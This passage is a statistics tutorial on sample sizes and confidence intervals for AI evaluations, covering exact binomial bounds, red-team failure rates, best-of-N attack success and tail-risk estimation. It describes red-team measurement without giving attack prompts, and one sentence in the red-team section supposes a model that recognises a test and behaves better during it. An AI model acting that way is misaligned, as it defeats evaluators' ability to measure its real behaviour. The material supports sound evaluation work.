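Switching from the Hoeffding formula to the exact calculation saves much more, cutting the number of trials by almost half at 95% confidence and by more than a quarter at 99.9%. The Chebyshev formula overestimates by even more. For a margin of 5 points at 99.9% confidence, it gives about 92 times the exact number.

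Evaluators still use the Hoeffding formula for pass/fail results. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), for example, scores a language model by how often it agrees with a reference about pairs of outputs, and uses the formula to calculate a sufficient number of pairs. Each pair counts as 1 or 0, so the exact calculation applies. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, 391 independently sampled pairs would be enough, whereas the formula gives 738.

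Chen's theorem can also measure the coverage of sample sizes that came from somewhere else, since steps 3 and 4 work for any n. These are the worst-case coverages of the three sizes for 95% confidence:

| Margin | Normal formula | Exact minimum | Hoeffding formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 94.6% (n = 97) | 95.3% (n = 101) | 99.2% (n = 185) |
| 5 points | 94.7% (n = 385) | 95.1% (n = 391) | 99.3% (n = 738) |
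| 1 point | 94.99% (n = 9,604) | 95.05% (n = 9,651) | 99.3% (n = 18,445) |

With the 385 trials given by the normal formula, the chance of missing by 5 points or more is at most about 5.3%, only slightly above the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept. Mattner's general error limit could not rule out a much larger excess. This result applies only when the formula assumes p = 1/2, not when it uses a smaller guess for p.

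The Hoeffding sizes give about 99.3% coverage when the evaluator wanted 95%. Someone who has already run 738 trials can claim a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, since the worst-case coverage for that n exceeds 99%. If they had chosen a margin of 3.7 points beforehand, the same trials would have supported it at 95%. But an evaluator who needs only 5 points at 95% has run 347 more trials than necessary.

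### Why extra trials can lower the guarantee

In the small example, a fifth trial lowered the guarantee, and the same thing happens with hundreds of trials. With a margin of 5 percentage points, 391 trials are enough for 95% confidence, but 400 are not.

This happens because acceptable counts come in whole numbers. At the points where coverage is lowest, Chen's second theorem implies that there are ⌈2nε⌉ − 1 acceptable counts. With a margin of 5 points, 2nε equals n/10, so there are 39 acceptable counts for every n from 391 to 400. As n grows across that range, the standard deviation of the number of successes grows in proportion to the square root of n, so the same 39 counts capture less of the distribution and coverage gradually falls. At 401 trials, a fortieth count becomes acceptable and coverage jumps up again.

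| Trials | Acceptable counts at the worst p | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 381 | 38 | 94.8% |
| 385 | 38 | 94.7% |
| 390 | 38 | 94.6% |
| 391 | 39 | 95.1% |
| 396 | 39 | 95.01% |
| 400 | 39 | 94.9% |
| 401 | 40 | 95.4% |

Worst-case coverage follows a sawtooth pattern as n grows, declining slowly and then rising suddenly. Each cycle lasts 1/(2ε) trials, which is 10 trials for a margin of 5 points and 50 for a margin of 1 point. The swings get smaller as n grows because any single count of successes is then less likely. Going from 390 to 391 trials raises worst-case coverage by about half a point, while in the earlier example with a margin of 15 points, going from 10 to 11 trials would raise it from 47.2% to 62.4%.

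For a margin of 5 points, sizes from 391 to 396 pass, 397 to 400 fail, and all sizes from 401 upwards pass. For a margin of 10 points, 101 to 104 pass, 105 fails, and all sizes from 106 upwards pass. At 105 trials and p = 1/2, the acceptable counts run from 43 to 62, and their probabilities add up to 94.96%.

Other exact binomial calculations have the same pattern. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, describes a "sawtooth" in tests of whether a success rate has changed. In its example, an airline wants to know how many flights it must observe to show that a new schedule has reduced late arrivals from 30%, and observing a few more flights can reduce the chance of detecting a real improvement. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes similarly erratic coverage in the textbook interval based on the normal approximation, and says that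 it persists far more than people appreciate.

The sawtooth also explains why nearly all of Chen's numbers end in 1. The smallest sufficient number is always the first in its tooth, just after a new count becomes acceptable. This suggests a shortcut, which is to round the normal formula's unrounded number up to the next multiple of 1/(2ε) and add one. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, 384.15 rounds up to 390, and adding one gives 391. For a margin of 1 point, 9,603.6 rounds up to 9,650, giving 9,651. The shortcut reproduces all fifteen numbers in Chen's table, which also covers margins of 0.5 and 0.1 points. This doesn't prove that it always works, so the answer is worth confirming with steps 3 and 4 of the algorithm.

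A similar approximation helps when the number of trials, n, is already fixed and there is no prior knowledge of p. It treats n as sufficient if the number of acceptable counts, ⌈2nε⌉ − 1, divided by √n is at least z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence. By this test, 391 trials are sufficient (39/19.77 = 1.97), but 400 are not (39/20 = 1.95). Very close cases need the full sum. At 396 trials, for example, the ratio is slightly below 1.96, but the exact coverage is slightly above 95%.

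Evaluators often end up with a different number of trials from the one they planned. They may round 391 up to 400, or lose a few runs to crashed servers. If crashes are more common on hard tasks, dropping those runs also biases the observed rate, and changing the number of trials can't correct that. The guarantee depends on how many trials count towards the observed rate, so that is the number to check. A shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point, as with 400 trials, will rarely change a decision, but in a test with ten or twenty trials, adding or losing one can matter a great deal.

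Another solution is to choose a size that stays sufficient if a few trials are added. Bayizere (2026) did this in *KinyaMed* to choose the size of the test set for an AI system that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. Bayizere required at least an 80% chance that the lower end of an exact 95% interval would clear a set threshold, and accepted a size only if the next nine sizes also met this requirement, so that the minimum would not be "an isolated lucky point".

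For Chen's problem with a margin of 5 points, Bayizere's rule would reject 391, because 397 fails, and select 401. The ten extra trials are worth running for a guarantee that still holds if more trials are added. With a margin of 1 point, however, checking nine further sizes is not enough, because each tooth is 50 trials long. The sizes from 9,651 to 9,660 all pass, but 9,700 falls short by a few thousandths of a percentage point. To be safe, the check should cover at least one full tooth.

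Bayizere's sample sizes serve a different purpose from Chen's and, unlike his, depend on a guess about the true rate. Showing that the system recognises more than 91% of critical cases requires 365 such cases in the test set if the true rate is 95%, but 1,535 if it is 93%.

### "Less than" or "at most"

Chen counts the estimate as correct only if its error is less than ε. Wu and Kawai require only that the error be at most ε, as do Rahme and Joseph and many other researchers. *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) also uses this definition, and gives an algorithm that runs the Hoeffding number of trials to guarantee it is met.

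The choice between "less than" and "at most" affects worst-case coverage only when 2nε is a whole number. In that case, two possible observed rates can be exactly ε away from p, one on each side. With 400 trials, a margin of 5 points and p = 1/2, these rates correspond to 180 and 220 successes. There are 39 acceptable counts under "less than", which excludes both, and 41 under "at most", which includes them. If p moves slightly to either side, one of the two drops out under "at most", so the worst case has 40 acceptable counts. Coverage there is 95.4%, so 400 trials are enough.

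When 2nε is not a whole number, at most one count can give an estimate exactly ε away from p. That estimate is a hit under the "at most" convention, but moving p slightly away from it makes it a miss, so the worst-case coverage is the same under both conventions.

Accepting errors of exactly ε therefore lowers the smallest sufficient number by one trial at 95% confidence. It falls from 101 to 100 for a margin of 10 points, from 391 to 390 for 5 points, and from 9,651 to 9,650 for 1 point. The sawtooth remains, and 397, 398 and 399 trials still fail for a margin of 5 points.

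The convention matters much more for very small tests. Ten trials with a margin of 15 points have a worst-case coverage of 47.2% under "less than" and 63.2% under "at most". In the example with a margin of 30 points, switching from "less than" to "at most" raises the worst-case coverage of five trials from 62.5% to 78.1%. Under "at most", adding the fifth trial therefore raises the guarantee, and adding the sixth lowers it to 77.5%. Anyone who reports such a calculation should say which convention they used.

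Rahme and Joseph disliked how sensitive the original requirement is to small changes in p and in the number of trials. With five trials, a margin of 10 percentage points and "at most", coverage is 62.5% if p is exactly 0.5 but 31.3% if p is 0.50000001. It is also 31.3% if p is 0.5 and the evaluator runs a sixth trial. For each p, they proposed using the most probable range of observed rates that contains p and is no wider than 2ε, even if that range isn't centred on p. They proved that checking a finite list of success rates is enough to find the worst case under this new requirement, nine years before Chen proved the same for the original one.

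Their version needs 370 trials for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence and 90 for a margin of 10 points, fewer than Chen's 391 and 101 because its guarantee is weaker. With 370 trials and p = 1/2, their range can include 166 successes, an error of 5.1 points. Near p = 1/2 the excess is tiny, but near 0 or 1 the range can be quite lopsided. An evaluator who intends to report "plus or minus 5 points" needs the original requirement, and therefore Chen's 391 trials.

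Boundary counts can also cause errors in software. Computers store most decimal fractions, including 0.05, only approximately, so rounding may put an error of exactly 5 points on either side of the limit. With 400 trials and p = 1/2, 39 counts are within the limit, and wrongly including one more is enough to make 400 trials appear to pass. A program can avoid rounding by writing the margin as 1/20 and comparing whole numbers. For k successes in n trials and p = 1/2, the condition |k/n − 1/2| < 1/20 is the same as |20k − 10n| < n.

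## Rare failures and red-team tests

The 391 trials that guarantee a margin of 5 points are enough even for a model that succeeds half the time. In a red-team test, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may give a harmful response in only 1% or 0.1% of trials. In the examples below, these responses are failures and p is the failure rate.

### When the failure rate is known to be low

Chen's search works for any range of rates, so an evaluator who is sure that p is at most b can run it on [0, b]. Suppose the evaluator is sure that a model fails at most 2% of the time and wants to estimate the failure rate to within 2 points at 95% confidence. With no prior knowledge of the rate, this margin takes 2,426 trials. The normal formula, using the variance at p = 0.02 instead of the largest possible variance, gives 3.8415 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.02² = 188.2, or 189 trials.

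A sample of 189 trials is slightly too small, because its coverage is only 94.1% when p is exactly 2%. The acceptable counts run from 1 to 7 failures. Eight or more failures occur 3.7% of the time, and no failures occur 2.2% of the time. With no failures, the observed rate is exactly 2 points too low, which counts as a miss because the inequality is strict. (If errors of exactly 2 points were acceptable, coverage at this rate would be 96.3%.) The exact search over [0, 0.02] gives 201 trials, with a worst-case coverage of 95.2%. Knowing that the rate is at most 2% reduces the number of trials needed by more than nine-tenths.

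The saving depends entirely on that knowledge. If the true failure rate is 5%, the estimate from the same 201 trials is within 2 points of it only 80% of the time, and if the true rate is 10%, only 65%. Sometimes the results show that the assumption was wrong. A model with a failure rate of 2% has nine or more failures in 201 trials only about 2% of the time, so an evaluator who sees 20 should drop both the assumption and the promised margin. A limit taken from an earlier version of the model, or from tests with different prompts, seems a weak basis for this plan.

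### Margins that shrink with the rate

A margin of 2 points is of little use when the failure rate is 0.1%, because the result would also be compatible with a rate twenty times as high. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show that the textbook interval can also miss the true rate when the margin is large compared with the rate. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 4 points, the normal formula, with the variance calculated at that rate, gives 24 trials. No failures occur in 79% of such tests, and the textbook interval then shrinks to zero because it uses the observed rate to estimate the spread. It therefore contains the true rate only 21% of the time.

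They recommend a relative margin, which is a fraction of the rate itself. The requirement becomes

P(|p̂ − p| < εp) > 1 − δ  for every p in [a, b]

Chen proves that checking a finite list of rates is again enough to find the lowest coverage. The list consists of a, b, and every point between them of the form ℓ/(n(1 + ε)) or ℓ/(n(1 − ε)), where ℓ is a whole number.

Here the lower limit, a, has to be greater than zero, because no number of trials works for every rate down to zero. An observed rate of zero is always 100% too low. The next possible observed rate, 1/n, is too high if p is below 1/(n(1 + ε)). Every possible result then falls outside the margin, so coverage is zero. With 1,000 trials and a relative margin of 10%, this happens at every failure rate below about 0.09%. Running more trials lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

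The normal formula shows what a relative margin costs. Replacing ε with εp gives

n = z² · (1 − p)/(ε²p)

When p is small, this amounts to choosing n so that the expected number of failures, np, is about z²/ε². At 95% confidence, a relative margin of 40% takes about 24 expected failures and a margin of 10% takes about 384, however rare the failures are. The number of trials therefore grows tenfold each time the rate falls tenfold. For a margin of 40%, McGrath and Burke calculate about 2,400 trials at a rate of 1%, 24,000 at 0.1% and 240,000 at 0.01%. Planning with the Clopper–Pearson interval takes about 40% more trials. They suggest relative margins between 10% and 50%, because smaller margins take a very large number of trials and coverage drops to about 90% when the margin is 75%.

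Many evaluators want relative precision for common failures but don't care about the exact value of a very low rate. Chen covers this case with a mixed requirement, which accepts the estimate if it is within an absolute margin ε_a or within a relative margin ε_r. The absolute margin is the wider of the two when p is below ε_a/ε_r, and the relative margin is wider above that. Because the absolute margin handles the lowest rates, a finite number of trials is enough for the whole range from 0 to 1. These are Chen's numbers for 95% confidence and a relative margin of 10%:

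| Absolute margin | Rate where the two margins are equal | Trials, either margin accepted | Trials, absolute margin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | 391 | 391 |
| 1 point | 10% | 3,501 | 9,651 |
| 0.5 points | 5% | 7,401 | 38,501 |
| 0.1 points | 1% | 38,501 | 960,501 |

The relative margin doesn't reduce the number of trials in the first row, because the absolute margin still applies at p = 1/2, but in the last row it reduces the number by a factor of 25. The success rates that need the most trials are now close to the rate at which the two margins are equal. At that rate the normal formula gives z²(1 − p)/(ε_a · ε_r), so halving the absolute margin only about doubles the number of trials.

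After a test with an absolute margin of 1 percentage point and a relative margin of 10%, an observed rate of 30% supports a range of 27.3% to 33.3% for the true rate. These limits are 0.3/1.1 and 0.3/0.9 because the relative margin is 10% of the true rate, not the observed rate.

### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to show that its failure rate is below some limit L, rather than estimate the rate. The simplest design is to run n trials and claim that the rate is below L only if none fails.

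If the true rate is L or higher, the probability of n clean trials is at most (1 − L)ⁿ. The claim is therefore wrong with probability at most δ if (1 − L)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L)

| Claim | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Solving for the limit instead gives the upper bound that n clean trials support, 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. Since δ^(1/n) equals exp(−ln(1/δ)/n), and 1 − exp(−x) is just under x for small x, the bound is just under ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation slightly overstates the upper bound, so it is conservative. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

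*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to eight collections of safety test prompts. A run with no failures on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. The largest collection has 2,100 prompts and supports a bound of 0.14%. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to support a failure rate below 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for a rate below 0.1%. These bounds assume that the prompts are independent trials, but prompts written from a shared template may not be independent.

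Some software reports the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only 2.5% for errors on each side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, where the upper bound after n trials with no failures is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 368 trials with no failures. An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can use the one-sided bound, which needs 69 fewer trials, provided the report states which bound it uses.

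A clean run carries little information about failure rates far below 3/n. Kaur compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on 520 prompts. The probability of a clean run is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean run hardly helps to tell them apart. A developer who claims to have halved the rate of a rare failure can't support the claim with a clean run of this size.

The Hoeffding formula overestimates the number of trials especially badly here. A clean run has an observed rate of zero, which is p below the true rate, so the margin ε for a limit of 1% is 0.01. With that margin, the one-sided bound exp(−2nε²) falls to 5% only at 14,979 trials, about 50 times the exact number of 299. The KL bound, from which the Hoeffding formula is derived, gives 299 as well. For an observed rate of zero, KL(0, p) = −ln(1 − p), so the bound exp(−n · KL(0, p)) equals (1 − p)ⁿ, the exact probability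 of a clean run.

### Allowing a few failures

With the zero-failure design, a single failure prevents the claim, so models that are well below the limit often fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

Allowing one failure means that the probability of zero or one failures must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

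0.99ⁿ + n · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The left side is 0.0502 for 472 trials and 0.0498 for 473, so the test needs 473. The same calculation gives the number of trials needed for two and three failures. The last two columns show how often a model with a lower failure rate passes.

| Failures allowed | Trials for "below 1%" at 95% | Passes if p = 0.1% | Passes if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
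| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

All four designs give the same protection against a wrong claim. The larger ones are more likely to pass a model whose failure rate is below the limit, though a model with half the allowed failure rate still fails the test more than half the time. If an evaluator expects a few failures from faulty test items or odd outputs, allowing one or two is probably worth the extra trials. If a single failure would block the release anyway, the zero-failure design needs fewer trials.

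The KL bound isn't exact once failures are allowed. With one allowed failure, it gives 573 trials, 100 more than necessary, so it is better to calculate the number by adding up the binomial terms.

The evaluator has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose someone plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then runs 174 more to try to pass the 473-trial test, which allows one failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, which is above the intended limit of 5%.

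### What an attack success rate counts

Red-team studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates are shares of goals rather than attacks, where a goal might be getting the model to help with a particular crime, and that studies differ in what counts as meeting a goal. Some sample one response per goal, while others sample many and count the goal as met if any of them is harmful.

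One comparison they examine gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. It used 392 responses per prompt for the new method and one for the established method. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 responses will be harmful 98% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that the new method is better.

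Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated sampling produces harmful responses without any attack. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, 160 prompts from an earlier study and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study had reported 31% with one response per prompt and 88% with its strongest attack, although it used a different automatic judge.

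Kaur cites the report Anthropic published with its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

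The sample sizes above count whichever unit the claim is about. To support the claim that fewer than 1% of prompts yield a harmful response within 100 attempts, an evaluator needs 299 randomly chosen prompts, each attempted 100 times without a harmful response, for a total of 29,900 responses. The same number of harmless responses to a single prompt would support an upper limit of 0.01% on the rate of harmful responses, but only for that prompt.

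When human red-teamers adapt as they go, the unit to count as a trial is even larger. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. A second trial starts afresh, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Counting each message as a trial could make a handful of attempts look like a sample of several hundred.

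Errors by the judge matter more when failures are rare. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

(detection rate) × p + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

where the detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, even a model that is never harmful gets through 299 trials without a flag only 5% of the time. Checking every flagged response by hand solves this cheaply, since there are few of them. Missed failures are harder to find. If the judge detects 80% of harmful responses, a true rate of 1% produces flags at a rate of only 0.8%, and ruling that out takes 373 clean trials instead of 299.

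### Converting one attempt into many

If every attempt has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. The average success rate for single attempts can be used as p if each attempt uses a new prompt drawn at random, because each attempt then has the average rate. Using the average gives the wrong result when an attacker repeats the same prompt k times, since some prompts are far more likely to succeed than others.

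In the extreme case where 1% of prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts per prompt still produce a failure on only 1% of prompts, far below the formula's 63%. When the formula is wrong, it is always too high, because (1 − p)ᵏ curves upwards as a function of p, so its average over prompts is at least its value at the average p. Working backwards from a rate for k attempts therefore gives too low an average for single attempts.

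Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that describes how the rate varies between prompts. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes on each prompt. For large k, the share of prompts that withstand every attempt is then roughly a constant times k^(−α), which falls much more slowly than (1 − p)ᵏ. One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, for an average rate of 9.1% per attempt:

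| Attempts per prompt | Formula with one shared p | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |

In tests on real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the lower success rate with a single attempt but the higher one with 15. Before choosing a sample size, an evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts a realistic attacker would make. However, the predictions assume a beta distribution and don't come with the kind of guarantee that an exact binomial calculation gives.

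When an AI agent carries out a long task, the limit a test can place on its chance of success depends on whether a failed attempt destroys earlier progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these 40 results support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on its chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chances at each milestone are no better in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check this.

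### Rates too low to sample directly

A model that answers a million requests a day could have a failure rate below 0.1% and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small test can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each, without using any technique to get around refusals. They compared the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in these samples with the share that did so when the model gave a single response, always choosing the most likely next word.

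| Model | Single response | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling avoids the need for such huge samples. It draws responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of about 0.01%, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any failures. Overall, it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Because the weights vary, the binomial sample sizes don't apply. The estimate can also be poor if the copy rarely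 produces some of the original's harmful responses, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind lack guarantees, and look for a lower bound on the failure rate of a single prompt. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains no failures. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give, and the failure rate is the sum of these probabilities over all harmful responses. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true rate, as long as the judge is right about those responses. This method can prove that a failure rate isn't negligible, but not that it is low, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

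*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from small tests. It estimates each prompt's failure probability and finds that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If each of n prompts gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of prompt i, so a few risky prompts can account for most of that chance. Using 900 prompts, the paper forecasts the highest failure probability among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look further, but a factor of ten either way is too imprecise to certify a limit.

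### Attacks and prompts outside the sample

A run of 299 trials with no failures bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Kaur shows why the bound doesn't extend to other prompts without a further assumption. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which makes up a tiny share of the test prompts but nearly all requests in real use. The test will probably find no failures, but the model will fail almost every time people use it. More trials from the same source would tighten the bound for test prompts without bounding the failure rate in real use.

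There is some evidence that test prompts differ from real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This doesn't show that the test prompts are poor samples of what attackers send, because they are meant to resemble attacks and the real requests came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

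The content of the prompts can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A failure rate measured on such prompts, whether high or low, has little to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators first write down what counts as a harmful response and what goals and resources they assume attackers have. Evaluators can then sample the test prompts from a stated population.

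A clean run may also mean only that the attacks were weak. Kaur suggests trying the same attacks on a model known to have the harmful behaviour. If a full red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a clean result is no evidence of which kind was tested. The evidence is also weaker if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it, since the attacks would then work less well on it than on the comparison model.

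## Reporting an interval after the trials

An evaluator who planned for a fixed margin can report the observed rate plus or minus that margin. Many evaluators instead run all the questions in a benchmark, count the successes, and then need a range of success rates that fits the count. Four formulas for this range are common. They give similar results when the sample is large and the success rate is moderate, but differ substantially when the sample is small or nearly every trial succeeds.

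### Four intervals for 18 successes in 20

Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 independent trials, for an observed rate of 90%. The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, applies the normal approximation and uses the observed rate to estimate the standard deviation:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The estimated standard deviation is 6.7 points, so at 95% confidence the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%. The upper limit is impossible.

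Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard deviation from p instead of p̂. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

At 95% confidence, z²/2 is 1.92, so the centre of the interval is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the results. Here the centre is 83.6%, and the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%.

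The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the success rate at which the probability of k or more successes is δ/2, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is δ/2. For 18 successes in 20 trials and δ = 0.05, the interval is 68.3% to 98.8%. A model with a success rate of 68.3% has a 2.5% chance of 18 or more successes, and a model with a rate of 98.8% has a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer.

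This construction guarantees at least 95% coverage. The whole interval lies above p only if the count is so high that a model with success rate p would reach it less than 2.5% of the time. The same limit applies to intervals that lie below p, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the plausibility of p after the test is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The resulting distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves an interval from 69.6% to 97.0%. An evaluator who accepts the prior can say that p has a 95% probability of being in this particular interval.

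| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% | 103.1% | 26.3 points |
| Wilson | 69.9% | 97.2% | 27.3 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% | 98.8% | 30.5 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% | 97.0% | 27.3 points |

The Clopper–Pearson limits are also points on beta distributions, as Thulin explains, so they are easy to compute and to compare with the Bayesian limits. In this example, both Bayesian limits come from a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit uses 18 and 3, as if there had been one fewer success, and the upper limit uses 19 and 2, as if there had been one fewer failure. Each change moves a limit outwards, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is always wider.

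### When every trial succeeds

If the model passes all 20 trials, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, which, taken literally, would mean that 20 correct answers prove the model never fails. McGrath and Burke described the same zero-width interval for an observed rate of 0%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens on real benchmarks (the CLT is the central limit theorem). In one example, a set of 20 questions, models had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some models' Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended past the possible range. With 20 questions, the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever a model gets 17, 18 or 19 right. The same problems appeared on the 15 questions of the 2025 AIME II mathematics contest.

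After 20 successes in 20 trials, the other three methods give more sensible intervals. Wilson gives 83.9% to 100%, Clopper–Pearson 83.2% to 100%, and the Bayesian method 83.9% to 99.9%.

The Bayesian interval leaves out 100% because it cuts off the top 2.5% of the distribution even when no trial has failed. With 100 trials, its upper limit is at most 99.975%, so it always misses the success rate of any model better than that. Reporting the shortest interval that holds 95% of the distribution avoids this, because after a perfect run the distribution is highest at 100%.

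### How often each interval contains the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 success rates at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They then computed each kind of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often it contained the rate that had generated the data. The results varied very little across five random seeds.

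With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they fell further short on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size. Wald intervals were also wider than other intervals with the same actual coverage.

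The Bayesian method was almost certain to do well on this test because the simulation drew success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. For any observed count, 95% of the rates that could have produced it then lie inside the interval, so average coverage is exactly 95% at any sample size. The runs that drew rates from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 50%, were more informative. In those runs, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew. The Wilson interval's good average coverage is stronger evidence, because the way the interval is constructed doesn't guarantee that coverage.

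The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals from 100 trials at particular success rates:

| Success rate | Wald | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
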